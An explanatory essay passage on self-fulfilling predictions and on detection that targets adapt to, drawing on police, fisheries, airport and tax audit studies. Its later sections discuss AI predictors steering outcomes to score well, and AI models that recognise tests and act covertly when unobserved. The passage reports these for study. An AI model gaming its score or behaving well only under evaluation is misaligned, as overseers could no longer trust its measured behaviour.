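In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) returns to the 1954 question with newer mathematics and reaches a more optimistic answer. He proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. Whether this contradicts the smuggler's case depends on what counts as accurate. Perdomo uses a standard called outcome indistinguishability, under which forecasts are accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn according to the forecasts.

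A forecaster can pass a weaker test of accuracy even when no single forecast would be correct. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the forecast is below 50 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. No single forecast is correct, but if the forecaster switches at random between 49 and 50 per cent, the event happens about half the time. The forecasts are therefore accurate when grouped together as "about 50 per cent", but far off when the 49s and 50s are checked separately.

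Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. This is easiest to see when several different forecasts would each be accurate. Suppose a respected analyst announces the probability that a bank like Merton's will fail this year. If the analyst says 50 per cent or less, depositors stay calm, and the bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing for ordinary reasons. If the analyst says more than 50 per cent, depositors run, and the bank has a 97 per cent chance of failing.

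| Announced chance of failure | What depositors do | Actual chance of failure | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | stay | 20% | 0.160 |
| 97% | run | 97% | 0.029 |

Both forecasts are correct, so an honest analyst could announce either one, and the choice determines whether the bank survives. If the analyst is paid for accuracy, they earn more by announcing the forecast that ruins the bank, because a bank in the middle of a run is more predictable than one that is only a bit risky.

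Economists have studied similar situations, called "sunspot" equilibria, since the 1980s, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* lists them among the later consequences of the 1954 papers. In a sunspot equilibrium, something that doesn't otherwise affect the economy, such as sunspots, can determine which of several outcomes occurs because everyone expects it to.

Whether this kind of choice exists depends on how people respond to the detector. If a higher forecast always leads to a lower result, as when criminals avoid the places that police watch, at most one forecast can be correct. The choice arises when forecasts fulfil themselves. In the urn model with equal crime rates, for example, police who expect 80 per cent of recorded crime in area A and send 80 per cent of their patrols there will be right on average, and the same is true of any other percentage.

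The forecasts still differ in how well they score. If patrols are split evenly, nobody can predict where the next recorded crime will be, and the average squared error is 0.25. If all patrols go to one area, the error is zero. If a program could choose among these forecasts and was rewarded only for accuracy on police records, it would do best by sending every officer to the same area.

### The Predict-O-Matic

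A program trained only to predict might not make such a choice. AI safety researchers debated this in 2019 using the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine from a story by Abram Demski. Its makers train it to minimise its errors, it answers questions about anything, and people act on its answers.

The post *Predictors as Agents* gives the example of two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who distrust each other. If a powerful predictor predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The post argues that a sufficiently capable predictor would learn that its answers affect events, work out which answers would come true if announced, and give whichever of them scores best.

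The post's author later concluded that this was wrong, for a reason that applies to ordinary retraining. Suppose the predictor currently gives answer A 70 per cent of the time and answer B 30 per cent of the time. Each answer comes true when given, so the new training data also contain 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. The best fit to those data is to keep the same proportions, even if B is easier to predict in detail. The author still expected training to give more weight to simple self-consistent answers, but as a side effect of how models learn rather than through a search for a better score. The bank that retrained its credit model in the ordinary way likewise returned to the stable point, even though the performative optimum had a lower error.

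Much of the debate was about whether a predictor must be aware of itself to steer the outcome. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would not steer by default. Its picture of the world might include a box on a desk whose predictions tend to come true, but it would have no particular reason to identify that box with itself. It also could not take its own answer into account while still working it out. A trained model has to learn about itself from evidence, just as people aren't born knowing how their brains work.

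Evan Hubinger replied that training tends to produce simple models. A predictor that needed a model of itself would have to store its prediction method twice, once to use and once to describe the box. A single copy would be simpler, so he expected training to merge the two. John_Maxwell answered that this might make the predictor unusually good at predicting the box without making it aware that it was the box.

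Lukas Finnveden's contribution seems the most useful because it doesn't depend on how the predictor represents itself. If the makers score the predictor on events that its own predictions have influenced, training will favour versions that find self-fulfilling answers, since those answers turn out to be right. He agreed that it probably wouldn't behave this way if they trained it only on events it could not have influenced, and then stopped training. Operators can check which case applies by looking at their training procedure.

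Demski added that a person and a predictor can steer the outcome together without any intent to do so. If someone often asks the predictor what they will do next and tends to follow the answer, their behaviour becomes more regular. The predictor learns these regularities, and the predictions the person is most likely to follow become the most accurate.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a follow-up, John_Maxwell accepts that a predictor could arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy in several ways. If operators keep repeating a question, and the predictor accounts each time for how people reacted to its last answer, its answers may gradually converge on one that fulfils itself. Two predictors with no model of themselves could do the same if each receives the other's predictions. A predictor might also assume that some other machine is always right, and revise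 its predicted future until that machine's forecasts come true in it.

The follow-up suggests asking the predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its answer. The operator can then ask separately about the effect of taking a particular action. A customs service, for example, would ask where smugglers would go if its officers stayed where they are. The service could check the answer only when it had ignored the forecast, so it would have to set aside some occasions on which to ignore forecasts.

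### What the score rewards

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning programs would exploit their influence on their own data. They built a simple game in which one move gives more reward now but makes the next round worse, while the other gives up a little reward now and makes the next round better. The game tests whether a program always chooses the first move, as it should if it optimizes only for the current round.

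Programs could fail this test even when they were designed to optimize only for the current round. One cause was an extra training procedure that compares several copies of the program over a longer period, keeps the ones that did best and adjusts the others to match. This procedure rewards copies that improved their own future results, even though no one intended it to. Engineers use such methods to tune ordinary models, so an operator might introduce the incentive without noticing.

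The researchers also simulated a service that recommends articles and learns from what users click. With a strong enough outer layer of training, the program gained some of its performance by changing who used the service and what they liked. The researchers then tried regularly moving each copy of the program between separate groups of users, so that no copy was affected by its own earlier choices. This removed the problem in the simple game. These small simulations show that the incentive can take effect, but not how often it does in deployed systems.

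Another approach is to change the reward. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome, and it is proper if honest forecasts score highest on average. That guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that when it does, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not an honest one.

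In the bandwagon example, let *p* now be the announced probability that the candidate will win, and let the true probability be *f*(*p*) = 0.6 + 0.3(*p* − 0.5). The correct forecast is 64.3 per cent. A forecaster paid for low squared error does best by announcing 75 per cent, which raises the true probability to 67.5 per cent. The announcement is 7.5 points too high, but the forecaster benefits for the same reason that the lending bank benefits from exaggerating its predictions of default.

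How far the forecaster exaggerates depends on the scoring rule. Let *G*(*p*) be the average score of someone who announces *p* and is right. For a smooth response, the best announcement satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

Here *f*′ is the influence of the forecast, *G*′ is how much the score improves as *p* rises, and *G*″ is how sharply *G* curves. For squared error, *G*(*p*) is −*p*(1 − *p*), which gives the gap of 7.5 points. If *G*(*p*) is instead *e* to the power 30*p*, the gap shrinks to one point, because the curve is so steep that even small errors lower the score a lot.

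Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when a question has two possible answers and the forecaster's influence is limited, some scoring rule brings the forecaster's best announcement as close as we like to a correct one. They also proved that this is impossible in general with more than two possible answers, so a customs service that asks which of five ports a shipment will come through can't rely on such a rule.

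A better scoring rule also doesn't stop the forecaster from choosing among forecasts that are all correct. Each of them scores exactly *G*(*p*), so the rule ranks the outcomes. With the steep rule, *G* rises with *p*, so a higher correct probability always scores more. If an analyst must announce the chance that the bank will *fail*, and 20 and 97 per cent are both correct, announcing 97 scores more, which gives the analyst a reason to start the run. If the question is the chance that the bank will *survive*, the correct answers are 80 and 3 per cent, and the analyst scores more by announcing 80 and keeping depositors calm.

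## Random checks and measurement outside the feedback loop

An operator without a reliable self-model can still use random checks, both to catch or deter offenders and to measure how much its detector misses. Inspections at unpredictable times and places help with the first because they are harder to avoid. For the second, the operator can examine a random sample of cases, regardless of the detector's output. This may take far more checks than deterrence does. For example, a rate of inspection that deters smugglers may be far too low to estimate how many there are.

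### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

In the two-lane example, the border service did best by choosing at random which lane to guard. That solution assumes the smuggler already knows how the service behaves, but real offenders have to find out. Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston (2019) point out in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* that predictable policing can therefore work better, at least at first. If drivers are slow to notice a new checkpoint, police will catch the most drunk drivers by going to the best road every time. Moving between roads is better only if drivers learn quickly.

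They tested this with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The main phase, in autumn 2011, covered 183 police stations serving about 30 million people. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network that backed the trial, 123 of these stations ran checkpoints and the rest were the comparison group. Each station's chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations always used the best of the three, on the same day of the week where possible. Others rotated among the three, and a random draw decided which road they used each night. The checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 pm, one to three times a week, for two to three months.

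| | Accidents at night | Deaths at night |
|---|---|---|
| All stations with checkpoints | down 17% | down 25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | down 29% | down 30% |
| Fixed checkpoints | no significant change | no significant change |

These figures cover the campaign and the 90 days after it. The paper's abstract attributes the 17 and 25 per cent to the rotating checkpoints, but its results section gives those figures for all the stations with checkpoints. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Daytime accidents rose by nearly 10 per cent in areas with rotating checkpoints, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier. The campaign as a whole had no significant effect when the researchers combined day and night, so the evidence that rotating checkpoints made the roads safer overall is weaker than the evidence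 that they did so at night.

A police chief who knew only how many drunk drivers were caught would have overestimated how well fixed checkpoints deterred drunk driving. Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night at these checkpoints when they checked more often, but accidents in those areas didn't fall significantly, which suggests that many drivers had taken another road. Rotating checkpoints caught about 10 per cent more drunk drivers per night than fixed ones, although two of the three roads were worse places to look. This difference could be due to chance, but if drivers hadn't avoided checkpoints, the fixed ones should have caught clearly more. Where police checked at least twice a week, the fixed checkpoints lost their advantage within the first two weeks.

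Sober drivers seem to have reacted too. Traffic on the checkpoint roads was 28 per cent lower than in the comparison areas, but drunk drivers probably make up only 2 or 3 per cent of traffic. Duflo and colleagues don't know why sober drivers stayed away. Some may have had no licence or wanted to avoid the delay.

Police can check some roads more often than others and still be unpredictable. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to search for the best campaign with the same number of checkpoints. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would have lasted 82 days and put 35 per cent of the checkpoints on the main road. If the police ran such campaigns regularly and drivers knew roughly what to expect, the best one would last 21 days and put 75 per cent there, because a short burst of checks would be enough to tell drivers that a campaign had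 begun. These numbers are rough, because data simulated from the model reproduced the advantage of rotating checkpoints in only one of two versions of the accident analysis.

The police also carried out only about 63 per cent of the planned checkpoints, and a random schedule is of little use if officers skip the nights they think are pointless. Teams from a reserve force, whom the police tracked by GPS and offered a better chance of a transfer, were 28 percentage points more likely to turn up than local officers.

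### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency to test ways of enforcing the ban in 2015. Fish vendors move between street markets in a fixed weekly pattern, and those who travel together form a circuit. Of the 106 circuits in the study, 83 received inspections. In 39 of these, inspectors came on a regular schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 am. In the other 44, the days changed from week to week. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

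To measure sales, the researchers sent "mystery shoppers", most of them women aged 40 to 50, like the markets' typical customers. The shoppers tried to buy hake at each stall and asked for it even if none was on display. They made about 900 visits over the month.

Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls where a shopper could buy hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the study's publicity campaign. Predictable inspections cut it by only 6 points, which could be due to chance, and the difference between the two schedules was statistically significant. Vendors facing predictable inspections seem to have moved their sales to the markets and weekdays that inspectors did not visit. The evidence for this is weaker because the agency itself chose which market in a circuit to visit.

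Visiting more often did not help. Inspections twice a week cut availability by 7 points and inspections once a week by 16, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that each visit teaches vendors how inspectors search. Vendors can learn this even when the schedule is unpredictable. Some kept hake in a cooler out of sight. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed that it had been frozen since August, when selling it was legal, and inspectors tended to let them off. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks.

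If the agency had counted only the fish on display, it would have overestimated its success. In markets with inspections but no publicity campaign, the share of stalls displaying fresh hake fell by 18 percentage points. When hidden and "frozen" fish were included, the fall was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

Unpredictable inspections also cost more because inspectors have to be on call for longer. The study's publicity campaign, which asked customers not to buy hake in September, was almost as cost-effective. Vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide or "freeze" any fish. The campaign reduced what they could earn from breaking the ban, so disguising the fish would not have helped them.

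Both trials lasted a few months at most, and the offenders were motorists and stallholders. A smuggling gang can put more effort into working out a schedule, or bribe someone who knows it. The trials are good evidence that ordinary offenders learn a fixed pattern within weeks, but little evidence about how long a random one keeps its advantage.

### Profiles and random searches at airports

The same question arose in airport security after the attacks of September 2001. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that choosing passengers for extra searches by profile can be less secure than choosing them at random. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied with a simple model, arguing that both supporters and critics of profiling had overlooked something.

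In their model, every passenger goes through basic screening, which stops an attacker with probability *p*₁. Some passengers also get a thorough search, which raises that probability to *p*₂. These are the passengers whom the profile flags, plus a random share *r* of the rest. If the profile flags an attacker with probability *C*, airport security stops an attempted attack with probability

$$Q = p_1 + (p_2 - p_1)\,\big[\,C + (1-C)\,r\,\big]$$

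An attacker goes ahead only if the chance of success, 1 − *Q*, is high enough. Suppose basic screening stops 20 per cent of attacks, a thorough search stops 85 per cent, the profile flags an attacker for a thorough search 60 per cent of the time, and there are no random searches. An attacker who doesn't know whether he has been flagged has a 41 per cent chance of success, so he attacks if he requires at least 25 per cent.

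Now suppose he first finds out whether the profile flags him. If it does, his chance of success is 15 per cent, so he gives up. If it doesn't, his chance is 80 per cent, so he attacks. He has a 40 per cent chance of not being flagged, so the overall probability of a successful attack is 40 per cent of 80 per cent, or 32 per cent. Testing the system has made a successful attack less likely, because without the test he would have attacked even if the profile flagged him.

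This depends heavily on how cautious the attacker is. The same arithmetic gives a different answer for other attackers.

| Chance of success the attacker requires | Successful attack, without testing | Successful attack, after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 25% | 41% | 32% |
| 50% | 0% | 32% |

An attacker who requires a 50 per cent chance of success would stay at home if he couldn't test the system, but goes ahead once he knows that the profile clears him. Martonosi and Barnett show that testing can also deter attackers, which answers critics who assumed that it always helps them, but this doesn't mean that operators should welcome testing.

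Their other result concerns where to spend effort. With no random searches, *Q* is *p*₁ + *C*(*p*₂ − *p*₁). Using what they call "mildly educated" guesses, they set *p*₁ at 20 per cent and both *p*₂ and *C* at 50 per cent, which gives a *Q* of 35 per cent. Raising *Q* to 40 per cent would take any one of these:

- a 5-point improvement in basic screening, which also improves the thorough search because that includes the basic one
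- a 10-point improvement in the thorough search alone
- an improvement of nearly 17 points in the profile's ability to flag attackers

Basic screening has the most effect because every attacker goes through it, and deterrence can increase the benefit. Suppose each attacker requires a minimum chance of success, and these minimums are spread evenly between 25 and 75 per cent. With *Q* at 35 per cent, 80 per cent of attackers would attack and 65 per cent of those would succeed, so the probability of a successful attack is 52 per cent. With *Q* at 40 per cent, 70 per cent would attack and 60 per cent would succeed, which gives 42 per cent. A 5-point improvement at the checkpoint therefore reduces the probability of a successful attack by 10 points.

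Nobody knows the real values. One published estimate put *C* between 90 and 96 per cent, but on 11 September 2001 the profile in use flagged only six of the 19 hijackers. Security staff gave several hijackers extra scrutiny but stopped none of them, because the searches of the time did not look for box cutters. The model also leaves out cost. Improving basic screening by five points would mean new equipment or longer queues for every passenger, and could easily cost more than improving profiling by 17 points.

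Random searches matter most when the profile fails. For an attacker who knows that the profile clears him, *C* is zero and *Q* is *p*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ − *p*₁). With the guessed values, randomly searching one passenger in ten raises *Q* from 20 to 23 per cent. The attacker can't avoid this increase by looking innocent, but it is small unless the searches are frequent or very thorough.

### What a random audit can measure

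Random checks done for measurement address selective labels, where the operator doesn't learn whether the cases the detector left unflagged were fraud. If the operator is equally likely to check any unflagged case, the share of fraud in the sample will, on average, equal the share among all unflagged cases.

Suppose the insurer whose fraudsters switched to genuine receipts gets 20,000 claims a month. By the third month, its model flags 660 claims and catches 180 frauds, down from 720 in the first month. The insurer then picks 500 of the other 19,340 claims at random and sends someone to check whether each claimant still has the goods. Since 820 of the unflagged claims are fraudulent, it should find about 21 frauds. Scaling up from 500 claims to 19,340 gives an estimate of about 810 missed frauds.

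Given sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 500 to 1,200, but even 500 would show that fraud has not fallen to 180 a month. Nearly all of the 21 will have genuine receipts, so the insurer also discovers the new method. But the investigators must check more than the model does, because if they had checked only the receipts, they would have passed the claims with genuine ones.

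The Rajasthan trial ended with an audit of this kind. At ordinary checkpoints, officers stopped the drivers they suspected and often waved families and elderly people through, so the share of drunk drivers among those stopped was a poor guide to the share among all drivers. For one last night, the researchers asked police to stop vehicles at random or at a fixed interval, such as one in ten. In comparison areas, 2.2 per cent of the drivers stopped this way were drunk.

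The police carried out this last check on each area's second-best road, where stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked before. They found far fewer drunk drivers there than in the comparison areas, although they should have found more if drivers had moved there from the main road. Drivers had apparently guessed that police on the main road might also be on the second. The researchers' model suggests that they moved to the third road instead, which this check didn't cover. Only 109 stations took part, so the result is less certain than the accident figures.

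### Why rare targets make audits expensive

If a share *b* of unflagged cases are real targets, and the operator wants an estimate that is usually (95 per cent of the time) within a fraction *d* of the truth, the number of random checks it needs is about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-b)}{d^2\,b}$$

For an estimate within 20 per cent of the truth, *d* is 0.2.

| Share of targets among unflagged cases | Random checks needed |
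|---|---|
| 5% | about 1,800 |
| 1% | about 9,500 |
| 0.04% | about 240,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 960 million |

The third row describes the bank in the earlier example, which missed 400 frauds among about a million payments. A random audit of 1,000 of those payments would find no fraud two times out of three. The last row describes one terrorist in a population of ten million, where the formula gives a number of checks far larger than the population. No sample can measure the detector's recall there, and the only way to be sure of finding the terrorist is to examine everyone.

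Finding nothing is also weak evidence. If *n* random checks find no targets, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 3,000 random searches that found nothing, a customs service could conclude only that fewer than about one parcel in 1,000 contains contraband. If it handles ten million parcels, as many as about 10,000 could still contain contraband.

An operator can save money by checking suspicious cases more often and giving each one less weight in the estimate of missed fraud. A bank might audit one in 100 payments with middling scores and one in 10,000 with low scores, then count each fraud it found as 100 or 10,000 frauds respectively. This works well when most missed frauds have middling scores. As thieves learn to get low scores, the estimate becomes less reliable, because it depends more on a handful of discoveries that each add 10,000 to the total.

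### Random tax audits

Tax authorities have used random audits for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most of the tax returns it audits because a scoring formula or some other lead makes them look suspicious, but it also audits a small random sample. The random audits help it estimate how much tax goes unpaid and update the scoring formula.

Random checks work well for tax returns because errors are common, so a sample of a few thousand returns contains many of them. The main objection is the burden on honest taxpayers, who must go through a long examination without being suspected of anything. In the mid-1990s, the IRS cancelled a planned round of random audits after complaints about this burden and budget cuts. For years afterwards, its formula for selecting audits relied on returns from 1988.

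Random selection can't correct mistakes in the examination. An auditor can compare a tax return with records from employers and banks, but money in a secret foreign account may not appear in any of them. The IRS therefore raises its estimates to allow for income that its examiners probably missed, and this adjustment depends on assumptions.

### Adding noise to find feedback

A random audit can show that a detector is missing more fraud than before, but not whether the detector itself caused the change. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2014), Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed a test for one such effect, where a model's predictions today affect its predictions tomorrow. Their example is a search engine that classifies pages as news partly by how often people click on them. If the engine displays "news" pages more prominently, people click on them more, and the classifier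 then rates them as more likely to be news.

Comparing today's scores with tomorrow's doesn't reveal this, because most pages would get similar scores on both days anyway. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random amount ν to each prediction before the system uses it. This noise has nothing to do with the page. If pages that got a positive amount today tend to score higher tomorrow, the published scores must have affected the data. When the effect is proportional to the prediction, its size is

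$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{tomorrow's prediction},\, \nu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\nu)}$$

Suppose a bank randomly raises or lowers each customer's risk score by one point before acting on it. A month later, the model gives an average score of 40.3 to customers whose scores were raised and 39.7 to those whose scores were lowered. The two-point difference has produced a 0.6-point difference in the later scores, so each extra point raises the next score by 0.3.

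The noise has to be small enough not to disturb the bank's decisions much, which makes the effect hard to measure. If next month's scores have a standard deviation of 10, a test on 10,000 customers would put the effect between about 0.1 and 0.5. The bank can narrow this range by predicting each customer's next score from the current one and analysing only the prediction error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2, the range becomes 0.26 to 0.34.

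Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also used noise in predictions, but to measure how predictions affect real outcomes. The method of Wager and colleagues measures only the effect on later predictions, so a customer whose score is lower next month may have reformed or may only have learned to look safe. However, engineers can use this method without knowing how predictions influence later ones. This is useful in a large company where many models use one another's results, which may have nobody who knows all the ways a prediction can affect later ones.

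Feedback often jumps at a threshold, for example when a score becomes high enough for a bank to freeze an account. A second version of the method can estimate such a jump if engineers know roughly where it is. Wager and colleagues tested this version by adding feedback to about 100,000 old records from a search engine's classifier, and it recovered the general shape of that feedback. The test did not detect feedback in a live system.

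The method is less suited to adversaries. It requires the same case to come back, but a smuggler may send his next parcel under another name. It also compares cases that received different amounts of noise, so it misses any reaction common to all of them. If every thief in the country reads about a bank's new detector and changes tactics, the change affects customers equally, whether the noise raised or lowered their scores.

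### Keeping a measure out of training

In Chile, the mystery shoppers found hidden hake that inspectors had missed, but the researchers never told the agency which stalls had sold it. They withheld this information to protect the vendors' privacy, which also kept the measurement reliable. Vendors were willing to sell to strangers because doing so had never led to a fine. If the agency had used the shoppers' reports to punish vendors, vendors would have become wary of unfamiliar customers, and the shoppers would have found less hake even if regular customers could buy as much as before.

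The same problem arises when an organisation trains people to satisfy a detector. Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 sales calls are misleading, and its detection software flags 60 of them. The firm then coaches its staff until the software flags no calls. The staff may have stopped misleading customers, or learned to do it in words the software doesn't recognise. The software gives the same result either way, so the firm can no longer use it to judge whether the coaching worked.

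A manager could estimate how many calls are still misleading by listening to 200 chosen at random. If one call in ten is misleading, she should hear about 20 of them. But she has to keep this check separate from the coaching. If the firm tries ten coaching courses and keeps the one after which she hears the fewest misleading calls, it may have picked the course that best teaches staff to mislead people without her noticing. Her check would still be useful, but less independent of the coaching.

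Training an AI model against a monitor can likewise make the monitor less informative about what the model is doing. OpenAI tries to limit this problem for its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. As of September 2026, it withholds the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring results. The graders then can't reward reasoning just for looking harmless, which should keep it more useful to people who read it for signs of trouble. The separation is incomplete because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding the answer can also change the reasoning.

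AI models can also recognise when someone is testing them. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules. In tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

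Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in them, but acts covertly in 4 per cent of the tests it mistakes for real work. Its measured rate of covert action would be 0.4 per cent, while its rate in real work could be as high as 4 per cent. Reviewing a random sample of the model's real work would avoid this error, as long as the model couldn't tell which tasks would be reviewed and the reviewers could recognise covert actions.
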